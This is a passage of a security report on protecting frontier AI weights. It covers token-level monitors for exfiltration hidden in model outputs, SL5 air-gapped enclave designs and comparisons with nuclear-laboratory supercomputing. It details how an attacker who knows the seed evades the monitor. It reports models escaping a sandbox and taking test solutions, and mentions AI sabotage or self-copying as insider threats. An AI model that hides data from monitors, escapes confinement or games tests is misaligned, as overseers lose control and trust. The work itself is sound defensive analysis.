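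They first tried the earlier rule in its simplest form, sounding an alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm went off on at least 98 per cent of honest streams of 250 answers. It also missed every case of one simple attack, because the attack picked only high-ranking tokens, which count as suspicious under the rule, not dangerous. The rule was meant to be used with some way of pooling results, so this is a harsh test, but it confirms that a company could not use the rule on its own.

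Their own method looks at how close the contest was between the two leading tokens. Rounding noise mostly changes the outcome when the two are nearly tied, so a mismatch where one token was well ahead is much more suspicious. For each answer, the monitor notes whether it contains a mismatch with at least a certain gap, and updates a running score:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The number q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a stake that the monitor sets from earlier answers. If q is 0.1 and λ is at its maximum of 5, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and one without a mismatch halves it. If exactly a tenth of honest answers contained mismatches, the score would on average stay the same.

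The monitor keeps seven such scores for different gaps and sounds an alarm when their average reaches 200. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of questions stay as they were when the researchers set q, so a company would have to recalibrate after every significant change.

When the attacker did not know the seed, and so could not tell which mismatches would look innocent, the monitor caught all 1,000 simulated attacks on each of four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data only where the two leading tokens were almost tied. The table gives the share of those attacks that the monitor caught within 250 answers, at three rates of hidden data.

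| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits per token: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The monitor never raised a false alarm, but it almost completely failed to catch the attacker on the last two models, which use a mixture-of-experts architecture like the largest open models. Their recomputed answers differed from the originals three to four times as often as those of the other two models, which made the attacker harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to conclude that the architecture is the cause.

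A monitor that misses an attacker within 250 answers could still catch the theft, since stealing a whole model would take billions of answers and the monitor would keep counting. The researchers also set q from only 125 honest answers, which forced a very cautious estimate. A company with millions of logged answers could set it much more tightly. But if the attacker produces mismatches no more often than honest noise does, the monitor won't detect the theft however many answers it counts.

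A developer therefore gains a lot by keeping the seed off the servers that hold the weights. A separate trusted machine could hold it and make the final choice of each token, so an intruder on the main servers would have to work without knowing the seed.

### 500 GB at 0.02 bits per token

A rate of 0.02 bits per token is within the range that the monitor missed on both mixture-of-experts models. A 500 GB copy of the reference model is 4 trillion bits, so the thief would need

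4 trillion ÷ 0.02 = 200 trillion tokens

A 150 GB copy would need 60 trillion.

Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a large service that produces 1,000 GB of text a day. At about 4.5 bytes per token of English, that is about 220 billion tokens a day, so the whole service would take two and a half years to produce 200 trillion. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million users reading ten pages each a day, which is about 670 billion tokens a day and would reach 200 trillion in 300 days. Neither figure is a count from a company, and the real volume may be much higher now that programs as well as people use these services.

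The thief would receive only the answers sent to its own accounts. With 200,000 accounts each receiving ten pages a day, collecting 200 trillion tokens would take about 410 years. At a thousand pages a day per account, it would take four years, and the 150 GB copy would take a little over one year.

For a text service, verification can therefore lengthen the theft of weights from days or weeks to years, provided the attacker cannot reach the logs, the seeds or the verification server. Nobody has published a similar test for images, speech or video, the formats in which the thefts Brown and colleagues describe finish fastest.

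Verification protects small secrets much less. At a leak rate of 0.02 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 12,800 tokens, about 19 pages of text. An account receiving ten pages a day would obtain the key in two days.

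## Can training and research continue inside an isolated network?

A company that keeps its strongest models for internal use doesn't need to connect customers to the weights, but its own staff and AI systems still have to work with them. Engineers load data, repair training runs and try out ideas every day. The draft SL5 standard proposes ways to do this behind an air gap, rather than describing what any company has done. It concentrates on things a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips.

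### One isolated network inside another

The design by Thiergart and colleagues has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, carries the company's development work and its internal use of its own models, and has no connection to any outside network. It can connect several data centres and offices (their example is an office in San Francisco) over encrypted links. Every machine on it must be in a "Red Zone", a hardened area built to the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding top-secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them.

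The inner layer consists of one or more Weight Enclaves, each inside a single facility, where the company trains the model, uses it to answer queries and studies how it works. An enclave contains as little software as possible. Its AI chips run only code the company has tested and cryptographically signed, down to the small programs that perform individual arithmetic operations. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network.

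Thiergart and colleagues also describe the enclaves as air-gapped, but in a looser sense, because only the outer network lacks any outside connection. Approved code enters an enclave through a controlled boundary, and programs in the outer network can send queries to the model and receive answers. An intruder in the outer network could therefore reach the enclave's interface without entering the building. The signing rule, the software at the boundary and the cap on outgoing data would then protect the weights.

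### Bringing in data and software

By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, the reference model needs 20 trillion tokens of training text, or about 90 TB of plain text, which fits on a few dozen drives. Images and video would take far more space, but the cap applies only to data going out. Inspecting the data is the slowest part of bringing it in.

Under the standard, everything from outside goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software there scans text, images, sound, video and configuration files for content meant to harm an AI system, such as training examples that plant a hidden behaviour, instructions that trick a model into ignoring its rules, or code that fools an AI reviewer. Material that passes can move inside, and the rest stays in quarantine until a person decides what to do with it.

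People can't read much of a training set. If the software flagged 0.1 per cent of 20 trillion tokens, reviewers would have about 15 billion words to read. One person reading 90,000 words a day would need about 760 working years. The standard therefore lets a company review only a sample large enough to check that the detector works. The company would probably discard most of the flagged text that nobody read, and lose some good data.

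Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors of poisoned data are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. They ask companies to record which detector version screened which data, so that staff can rescreen the data when a better version appears. A model may already have trained on poisoned examples by then.

Staff would notice the delays to software more often. Today, a researcher can download a new code library in seconds. Inside the SL5 Network, the library would have to pass through staging, and any flagged file would wait for a person to review it. Staff would also lose access to the live web, including documentation, forums and new papers, as would AI systems that search the web.

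A company can reduce the disruption of losing internet access by preparing early. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a company's chief information security officer, proposes finding out, with employees' consent, which websites they use and looking for a substitute for each. Downloaded copies work for reference material such as Wikipedia, and a daily batch of new papers would arrive only a little late, but copies can't replace sites where people ask questions and wait for replies.

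### Debugging a training run

When a training run goes wrong, an engineer usually opens an interactive session on the affected machines, runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to try next. Someone who took over that session could run any code next to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding inside the enclaves, so each new diagnostic program must be tested and signed before it can run.

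The delay applies to every attempt to find a fault. If a fault takes 20 attempts to find, an interactive session at five minutes per attempt finds it in under two hours. If testing and signing took four hours per attempt, the search would take 80 working hours, or two weeks, while a costly cluster stood idle or trained badly. The four hours are only an illustration, because the standard sets no time and a company could test a small diagnostic program quickly.

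Engineers could avoid many of these delays by getting a broad set of diagnostic tools signed before the run begins. They could also reproduce a fault with a small model in the outer network, where they can still work interactively. Neither method helps much with a fault that nobody foresaw and that appears only on thousands of chips or after weeks of training.

The cap on outgoing data also limits what engineers can see from outside the enclave. A run that takes a step every ten seconds and records 1,000 four-byte measurements per step produces 35 MB of logs a day, or 12.6 GB a year, which exceeds a 10 GB annual cap. Programs inside the enclave would have to summarise the logs, so engineers elsewhere would see less detail. An engineer who wanted the full record would have to read it in the building.

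### Studying a model's internals

Isolation hinders interpretability research more than debugging, because researchers often don't know what to measure next until they see the last result. Much of the code they run was written an hour earlier and is useful only once, so reviewing each program is hard to justify.

The cap on outgoing data also prevents researchers from exporting the activations they save from a model's layers, so they have to analyze them inside the enclave.

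A company could sign one general tool that takes a text and a layer number and returns a summary, so researchers could ask many questions without a new review each time. But every feature that makes the tool more flexible also gives an intruder more ways to misuse it, and a tool that could compute anything would amount to the interactive session that the standard bans. Thiergart and colleagues also want AI chips to accept only approved sequences of operations, but leave open whether that is feasible for interpretability, or even for training.

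Researchers can still work freely on weaker models outside the enclaves, which is useful for developing methods. But weaker models are a poor way to find out whether the strongest model behaves dangerously, since they may not share the behaviour. Independent researchers would also find it much harder to study the strongest model. The standard requires a continuous escort in a Red Zone for any visitor without the highest level of company clearance.

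### AI systems that run experiments

The standard is most permissive for automated research. The strongest model stays in the enclave and writes experiment code, which crosses to the outer network without a full human review and runs there in a confined machine with few privileges. An AI researcher could therefore test many ideas on small models within minutes.

The cap leaves reasonable room for sending programs out. A 2,000-token program is about 4 KB at 2 bytes per token, so a cap of 10 GB a year allows about 6,800 programs a day, or nearly seven each for 1,000 AI researchers. An AI researcher that works around the clock might write many more, but it could send small corrections instead of whole programs. The cap does not apply to the results, which flow inward.

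Experiments on the strongest model are much slower, because their code has to run next to the weights and needs a signature. If 1,000 AI researchers each submitted one 500-line program a day, and a careful reviewer could check 2,000 lines a day, the company would need 250 reviewers. AI reviewers could do part of the work, but then the security of the weights would depend on AI systems judging code written by similar systems.

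The confined machines also have to keep programs from escaping. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how the models that escaped OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 then took test solutions from a Hugging Face production database, in a chain of attacks that included stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities. A program that escaped inside the SL5 Network would still be behind the air gap, but it might reach other teams' research or the enclave's interface. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves out as insider threats, but their first draft contains no measures specific to them.

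### Training across several sites

An enclave has to fit inside one facility, and a company may not find enough electricity for its largest training run in one place. Some training methods can split a run between sites that train on different data and regularly combine their changes to the weights. Under the standard, transfers between enclaves above the cap have to travel on encrypted physical media.

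One copy of the reference model fits on a single drive. The table below assumes a drive that reads and writes 2 GB per second and a 12-hour journey. The network rows show the time for the same transfer over links that the standard prohibits between enclaves. The last column is the data a site needs to resume training, if it keeps the weights and two running averages for each weight, all at 32 bits.

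| Route | 500 GB (4-bit copy) | 2 TB (16-bit copy) | 12 TB (full training state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted drive | 12 hours | 12.5 hours | 15 hours |
| Link of 1 gigabit per second | 1.1 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 hours |
| Link of 10 gigabits per second | 7 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Link of 100 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | 3 minutes | 16 minutes |

Moving a finished model to another site therefore takes about half a day, plus time for approvals. Two people must authorise any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest clearance. The delay would barely affect a company that moves models only a few times a year.

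Joint training is far harder because of the delay in moving data, rather than the volume. A courier carrying 2 TB in 12.5 hours moves about 350 million bits per second, and a second drive doubles the rate. But adding drives doesn't shorten the journey, and in ordinary training the chips combine their changes after every step, so each step would have to wait for a delivery.

Some training methods exchange data less often. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, describes one called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately and synchronise only occasionally, for example every 100 steps. At ten seconds a step, that is about every 17 minutes. If sites exchanged data once a day, they would train separately for 8,640 steps, 86 times as long, and their copies of the model might drift too far apart for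 combining them to help.

Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could do reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and exchange their weight changes on physical media once a day. This may suit reinforcement learning better than other training because much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which a site can do with day-old weights. But two sites exchanging drives daily for 90 days would send 180 shipments, each of which could be stolen. A single drive would hold only changes to the weights, but a thief who had the starting weights and could decrypt every shipment could rebuild the model.

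They leave open whether any of this is workable. This depends partly on whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state, which they also leave open. If the links were safe enough, sites could exchange 2 TB in under half an hour over a 10-gigabit link. But a link fast enough for joint training could carry the whole model out just as quickly, so the cap would no longer protect the weights on that route. The company would be relying on the encryptors and on the security of the site at the other end. A company with several sites might do better to keep each training run in one building and use its other sites for running models and experiments.

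### Would automated research make isolation affordable?

The standard is mainly meant for a company that has almost fully automated its own research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that AI might be one to two years from autonomously building its successor.

Automating research would probably make an isolated network easier to work with, because most of the burden falls on people, who have to travel to a secure building, leave their phones outside and submit to background checks. AI systems that do research already run inside the data centre. An AI company can also install its own models inside the network, so unlike other organisations that isolate their networks, it does not lose its AI tools when it cuts the internet connection.

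While people still do much of the research, isolation is most disruptive, and the models may already be valuable enough for a state to steal. A company that waited for automation to make isolation easier would leave its models exposed in the meantime and during the switch itself, which the Institute for Security and Technology aims to shorten to three to six months.

### Speed, hiring and collaboration

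In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, points out that a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind rivals that don't. He recommends that the US develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them, since having the option doesn't slow anyone down. His plan begins with small government-backed pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones from scratch. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the government would own them under a public-private arrangement like that of the Energy Department's national laboratories.

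The size of the slowdown is unknown, and none of the proposals measures it. If isolation made research 10 per cent slower, a company would lose a little over a month each year to an otherwise equally fast rival, and a six-month lead would last five years. At 50 per cent, the same lead would be gone in a year. Theft of the weights could wipe out much of the lead at once, so the case for isolation depends on the slowdown, the chance of theft and the size of the lead. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports OpenAI's estimate that continuous monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work. That extra computing comes from monitoring AI systems, which an isolated network would also need, rather than from isolation itself.

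Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, raised hiring as a main concern in a talk she gave before the standard existed. In *Security*, she observed that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens and that government clearances take too long. She also thought companies would find it extremely hard to move their best engineers to data centres in the desert.

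The standard partly addresses these points. Encrypted links let engineers work from an office in a city, and a company can do its own vetting at five levels of sensitivity. The vetting is still intrusive. Staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company checks them again every 13 to 18 months. Those with more access have to report foreign contacts and travel, and those at the highest level face restrictions that continue after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state, and have not settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

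The city office would also be a Red Zone, where at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Staff could not work on the network from home. The standard bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing in Red Zones, so teams at two sites could share files over the encrypted link but could not hold a video meeting at their desks.

Protecting research ideas is even more burdensome, because people carry ideas in their heads. At the strictest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody works on the most sensitive ideas remotely, travel is restricted, and staff might live on site. No one may belong to more than one of the most secret groups, which is a particular problem in AI research because good ideas often come from combining several fields. In a talk, Thiergart called the secrecy rules typical of US government programmes prohibitively costly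 for the industry. A company can avoid part of this burden by protecting its weights more strictly than its ideas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider reasonable if the weights are the likelier target.

The experts at the workshop did not dispute that strong security was needed or that it would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the expense for a particular company. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research, and most of the others were security specialists, so the panel was better placed to judge the threats than the damage to research.

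Some of the damage comes from changing everything at once. The forum post recommends starting with slow tasks that inconvenience nobody, such as laying extra network cables and leaving them unused. A company could also give engineers an early version of a secure system for reaching the weights, then let them return to their old methods while the security team fixes what annoyed them. If the company waited for an emergency, the engineers would have to use whatever the team could build in a hurry.

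### What companies say they have isolated

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto offline computers. According to McKay's summary in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, the article also described fingerprint scanners and a policy of "information tenting" that limited who could see sensitive algorithms and discuss them in shared spaces. Dataconomy (2025) added that connections to outside networks needed explicit approval. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that OpenAI had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and had kept teams apart while developing its o1 model. The three accounts overlap closely and appear to rely on the same report, so they do not confirm one another. They mention proprietary technology and critical data, but not whether the weights of OpenAI's leading models were on the offline machines.

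OpenAI lists access controls, hardened infrastructure and controls on outgoing traffic among its defences against cyber misuse. These measures restrict a connected network but do not isolate it. The same is true of the limits Anthropic announced in May 2025 and Anthropic's 2026 default block on outgoing traffic.

Security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have also helped to plan for stricter isolation. The SL5 standard lists OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Dane Stuckey, and Anthropic's deputy CISO, Jason Clinton, as contributors, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

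## What does classified supercomputing at the nuclear weapons laboratories show?

The US government has run supercomputers on isolated networks for decades. Three laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, maintain the country's nuclear warheads for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. The United States has not tested a warhead by detonating it since 1992, so the laboratories use simulations to check the ageing weapons. Their simulation programs and test data are among the government's most closely guarded secrets. In 2025 Los Alamos also received the weights of a commercial AI model.

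### Neighbouring machines on separate networks

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory divides its computers between networks according to how secret their work is. Its *Livermore Computing Systems Summary* lists Tuolumne, then the tenth-fastest supercomputer in the world, on an unclassified network with several smaller machines. El Capitan, a much larger sister system, is used for weapons work. ITPro's *El Capitan powers up, becomes fastest supercomputer in the world* reported its measured speed as 1.742 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second).

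The two machines stand side by side. ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025) describes a reporter's walk among them on the day of El Capitan's dedication. Visitors normally may not bring phones or other electronics into the area, but Livermore made an exception that day. The main separation is therefore between the networks, and the room's access rules add a further layer. If the machines share a hall, this arrangement is looser than RAND's SL4, which keeps machines that hold weights out of rooms with untrusted devices.

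Livermore has supercomputers of the same design on both sides of the air gap. Programmers can develop and debug code on Tuolumne, where they can download libraries and ask the manufacturer's engineers for help, and then carry the finished code across to El Capitan. Tuolumne runs TOSS, an operating system that the three laboratories maintain together, so staff can also test updates on unclassified machines first. An AI developer could copy this practice cheaply by building a small connected cluster with the same chips and software as the isolated one. Engineers could then reproduce many faults without accessing the weights.

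### Moving a machine behind the gap

The laboratories often build a supercomputer in the open and isolate it later.

| Machine | Laboratory | Early work | Move to classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | Livermore | Trial runs on scientific problems | Completed in April 2013 |
| Venado | Los Alamos | Materials, disease and power-grid research from 2024 | 2025 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | Testing after it came online in 2024 | Planned for March 2025 |

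Johnston (2013) quoted an official who said Sequoia's early runs helped prepare the machine for its classified work. Livermore Vine (2025) reported the planned date of El Capitan's move to classified work while the machine was still in testing, so the reporter with the phone probably saw it before it held any classified data. Los Alamos bought Venado partly with the later move in mind, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024).

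New supercomputers break often, and the open period lets their builders find the faults before access rules become strict. An AI developer has the same reason to delay isolation. NIST's draft analysis of AI data centres reports that hardware in the largest ones fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks.

But malware that gets in while a machine is connected can remain after the move. NIST warns about firmware, the low-level software built into components such as network cards and servers' management controllers. Malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a replaced disk. A developer that copied the laboratories' method would have to check or rewrite the firmware in every server before bringing in the weights. Disconnecting the servers would not make an implant harmless, since Stuxnet did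 its damage without needing a reply from outside.

Moving the machine also takes it away from everyone who lacks a clearance. When Los Alamos moved Venado, it cut off several ongoing research projects, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which is based on a January 2026 visit. This was a main reason for ordering two new machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science. Vox expected both in summer 2026, but *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NNSA's July schedule had Mission fully deployed in 2027 and Vision in 2028. Scientists doing open research may therefore wait about three years for a full replacement.

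### Three laboratories on one network

Scientists do not have to be near the computer they use. All three laboratories share El Capitan and Venado over encrypted lines, although Livermore and Los Alamos are more than 1,000 km apart.

The laboratories' network links are the best available precedent for the SL5 standard's plan to connect data centres and city offices in the same way. The government trusts such links with nuclear weapons data, so it evidently considers them secure enough against other states. This doesn't prove that they are, because a state that had broken into one would keep quiet about it. The laboratories also use encryption equipment and keys that the NSA approves, which a private company cannot simply buy.

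The laboratories have also tried training an AI model together. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype led by Sandia. Each laboratory trained a copy of the model on its own data. After each round, software collected and averaged the three sets of weights, then sent the combined model back for the next round. This method, called federated learning, let the laboratories benefit from one another's data without exchanging it. They still needed a memorandum of understanding on how weights could travel between them.

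It is unclear whether the prototype ran on the classified networks. Even if it did, it would be an awkward precedent for an AI company. The laboratories wanted to keep their data on site and were willing to send the weights, whereas an AI company most wants to keep the weights from moving. With the 2 TB reference model, two sites would each send a full copy to the third and receive the average back. That is 8 TB of traffic per round, which would take 800 years under a cap of 10 GB a year.

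Exchanging weights may also reveal some of the training data. NIST's draft notes that it is hard to prove a model has not memorised sensitive information. Weights trained on warhead data would probably need the same protection as the data.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, with Microsoft's help. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that it would be o1 or another model from the same series, and the model that arrived was o3.

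According to Vox, OpenAI's representatives brought the o3 weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a 16-bit copy of the reference model would fit on one pocket-sized drive, so the precautions were about custody of the weights, not their physical size. Carrying the weights in also avoided the need for a network link to the machine fast enough to receive them, which could have been used to send them out again.

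Accounts differ slightly on when Los Alamos moved Venado to a secure network. Vox dates the move to August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that the machine was running o3 and had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". If Vox's dates are right, the weights may have been on Venado for up to three months before the move, although Vox also describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no link to the wider internet.

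Venado has 2,560 chips that combine a processor with an AI accelerator, and 920 ordinary processor chips. Vox gives its speed as about 10 exaflops, more than three times El Capitan's theoretical peak, but ranks it 22nd in the world. The 10 exaflops figure is almost certainly for calculations with the low-precision numbers that AI models use, while the ranking is based on the high-precision calculations that physics simulations need.

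Staff at all three laboratories can use the model by typing questions on their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that about 15,000 scientists would get access. The Albuquerque Journal quoted OpenAI as saying "up to 15,000", which is a ceiling from before the move, not a count of users. On a classified network, people also need a clearance, which for most weapons data is the Energy Department's Q clearance. It requires a long background investigation and, with rare exceptions, US citizenship.

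Los Alamos lists the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats among the uses. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, added analysing diagnostic data, designing experiments and running facilities. OpenAI said its researchers with clearances would review some uses and advise on safety. This partly makes up for the supervision a developer loses when its model runs on someone else's machines.

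Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". This is encouraging evidence that people will use a model behind an air gap. That dependence also means an outage would quickly bring complaints, and under that kind of pressure staff elsewhere have opened connections they should have left closed.

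The 15,000 users get answers but not the weights. Only the machine's administrators need access to the weight files, which fits the advice of some of RAND's experts to keep that group in the low tens.

If each of the 15,000 people received ten pages of text (30 KB) every working day, Venado would send out about 110 GB a year, 11 times a cap of 10 GB. A thief who could use all of that traffic would need four and a half years to move 500 GB, and would still have to get it off the classified network. So a workforce of this size can have a useful text service under a cap that protects a large model for several years, but not under the strictest caps that RAND suggested.

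Updates are the weakest part of the precedent. The announcement and Vox's article describe one delivery. A replacement for o3 would presumably have to come the same way, because its weights would be new, and somebody would have to check the accompanying software before installing it. That would suit a laboratory that took a new model once or twice a year, but a company that changes its models every week would need constant deliveries by courier or would have to do the training inside the air-gapped network.

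### From Venado to the Genesis Mission

Los Alamos used an outside company's finished model, but the laboratories also want models trained on their own classified data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing for NNSA's simulation programme, said in connection with the federated prototype that the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain such models. Sandia's project leader, Siva Rajamanickam, said that commercial models often answer weapons-related questions poorly. Regular training on classified data would be far better evidence than Venado, because training needs constant repairs, large flows of data and frequent software changes.

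In November 2025, the White House made the effort part of the Genesis Mission, a broader Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI. The department presents the programme as aimed at discovery, but Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* argues that its first public challenges suggest a focus on weapons. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, writes in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the weapons laboratories are building an "interconnected web of supercomputers" that will use the government's classified data.

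Williams cites Aires Tide, a vehicle for measuring the conditions a weapon meets on its way to a target. A team designed it with generative AI and built it partly by 3D printing. Williams presents it as proof that AI can produce such systems faster and more cheaply, but he does not say that the team used a model on a classified network, so the example does not show how well AI works behind an air gap.

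NNSA (2026) says the computer maker HPE will build Mission and Vision around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. NNSA, HPE and Nvidia are designing the machines together, and the first server was due at Los Alamos in the summer of 2026 for evaluation. This lets the laboratories ask for security features before the chips are final. A frontier AI company that buys far more chips should have at least as much influence over Nvidia.

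Connecting more machines would make each one more useful, but it would also give an attacker more people and sites to target.

### Tapes, hard drives and disks

Los Alamos has had four well-known security failures since the 1990s, and every one of them concerned something a person could carry.

Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who worked on weapons simulation programs, moved files from the classified network to an unclassified one in 1993 and 1994 and copied them onto portable tapes. A federal grand jury indicted him in December 1999 on 59 counts. The government said he had copied 806 MB and that seven tapes were missing. Lee spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement, and in September 2000 pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information. The government dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment. Lee said he had destroyed the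 tapes, and nobody proved that any of them reached another country.

Lee's case is a warning about insiders, whatever his motives, because he had permission to read the files he copied. Those files totaled 806 MB, and a 500 GB copy of the reference model is more than 600 times as large. An egress cap of 10 GB a year would have let all his files through in a month.

In May 2000, laboratory staff found that two hard drives were missing from a vault. A team that responds to threats involving nuclear devices used the drives, which held technical information about weapons. They turned up in June behind a photocopier, in a secure area that investigators had already searched. Nobody has publicly established who put them there or whether anyone copied them. The laboratory had kept the drives off every network, but this did not help it identify who had taken them from the vault.

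The 2004 failure cost the most. That July, staff could not account for two classified disks, and in the same week a laser injured a student's eye. The director, Pete Nanos, stopped almost all work at the laboratory, and parts of it stayed closed for months. Investigators then concluded that the disks had never existed, although someone had issued bar codes for them and entered them in the inventory. Congress's audit office reported in 2005 that the laboratory estimated the cost at about $121 million and NNSA at about $370 million. The two estimates covered different costs, and the auditors thought no one would ever know the true total.

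An AI company would find it very hard to stop all its research for months over a clerical error, but ignoring missing disks would make its inventory worthless. It could avoid this dilemma by having few storage devices to count. A site that allows ten registered drives can check every one each evening, but a site with thousands will always have some that nobody can find. Separate enclaves would also help, because the company could halt work in one while the others continued.

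The Energy Department had already announced in May 2004 that it would move classified desktop work to computers without removable storage, but the change came too late to prevent the next case. In October 2006 police found classified papers and USB drives at a mobile home in Los Alamos. They belonged to a woman who had worked for a contractor scanning old documents for the laboratory's archive. The department's inspector general found that the laboratory had left open some computer ports that could be used to copy classified data and had applied its own security rules inconsistently. In 2007 the department proposed fines of $3.3 million against the laboratory's former and new operators.

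Los Alamos had known since at least 1999 that people could carry secrets out on small media, but it still had working USB ports in 2006. The US military banned USB drives in 2008, after the Agent.btz worm infected its networks.

These cases can make the laboratories look worse than a private company with the same lapses, because Los Alamos answers to Congress, auditors and an inspector general, who publish much of what they find. An AI company that lost a drive might never tell anyone. The record also omits any thefts that nobody noticed, whether by a person or through a network.

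### Supercomputing practice in NIST's draft

NIST's July 2026 draft is the most direct attempt to apply supercomputing security to AI. In it, Yang Guo and Bennett Tomlinson start from an earlier NIST design that splits a supercomputer into four zones. The computing zone holds the processors, the storage zone holds the data, users log in through the access zone, and administrators run the system from the management zone. Guo and Tomlinson apply the same zones to AI data centres and examine what is different in each.

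Supercomputers and AI data centres differ most in their access zones. A supercomputer's access zone lets in a limited number of researchers. An AI data centre's also has to take requests from customers' programs, bring in training data and sometimes share models with outsiders. NIST concludes that this zone faces greater threats, so the management zone has to log and monitor more. For some high-security sites, NIST suggests limiting the rate of data through the gateways in both directions, but gives no figure.

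NIST also finds that AI companies adopt hardware and software faster than anyone can write security procedures for them. One of its examples is PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for training models, for which attackers planted a malicious component in December 2022. An isolated site that imported new versions promptly could have brought in that component with its approved software. Older physics codes change too, but a laboratory can delay an update for weeks without serious harm. An AI company that waits that long may go without a faster training method that its rivals are already using.

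The draft recommends requiring a person's approval for the most serious actions, such as releasing a model, and continuously checking every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside. That advice fits the history at Los Alamos, where Lee was a trusted user. But NIST leaves the site's perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort, so a company that followed the draft could still lose a drive from a vault.

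The draft also does not carry over the rules for classified machines. By law, NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems without special approval, and the draft builds on earlier work by a group of agencies, national laboratories, companies and universities concerned with supercomputing in general. The comparison was still under discussion when the draft came out. The July workshop programme from NIST (2026) lists a talk by Lowell Wofford of Amazon's cloud business titled "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?"

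### A laboratory and an AI company compared

| | Weapons laboratories | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Venado has 2,560 AI accelerators | Tens of thousands of accelerators or more in one network |
| Software | Can wait for checks before an update | Loses ground to rivals while it waits |
| Workforce | Mostly US citizens with government clearances for classified work | Many engineers from other countries, vetted by the company |
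| Users | Up to 15,000 known scientists | Up to hundreds of millions of customers |
| Legal powers | Secrecy laws specific to nuclear weapons, fines for contractors | Contracts, trade-secret law and general criminal law |

Scale is a smaller obstacle to air-gapping an AI cluster than it seems, because an air gap doesn't limit the speed of the network inside the building. A bigger cluster does need more repairs, so more people and spare parts go in and out. NIST adds that the complexity and speed of such large systems make it much harder to monitor them and spot unusual activity as it happens. El Capitan, a classified machine, also has tens of thousands of accelerators, so the laboratories already deal with some of these problems.

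The bigger difference is in the users. The laboratories know everyone who can query Venado, can revoke their clearances, and can search them at the gate. None of these controls work for a public service, where an attacker can open an account. The laboratories are therefore a good precedent for a company's internal use of its strongest model, but offer very little guidance on selling access to it.

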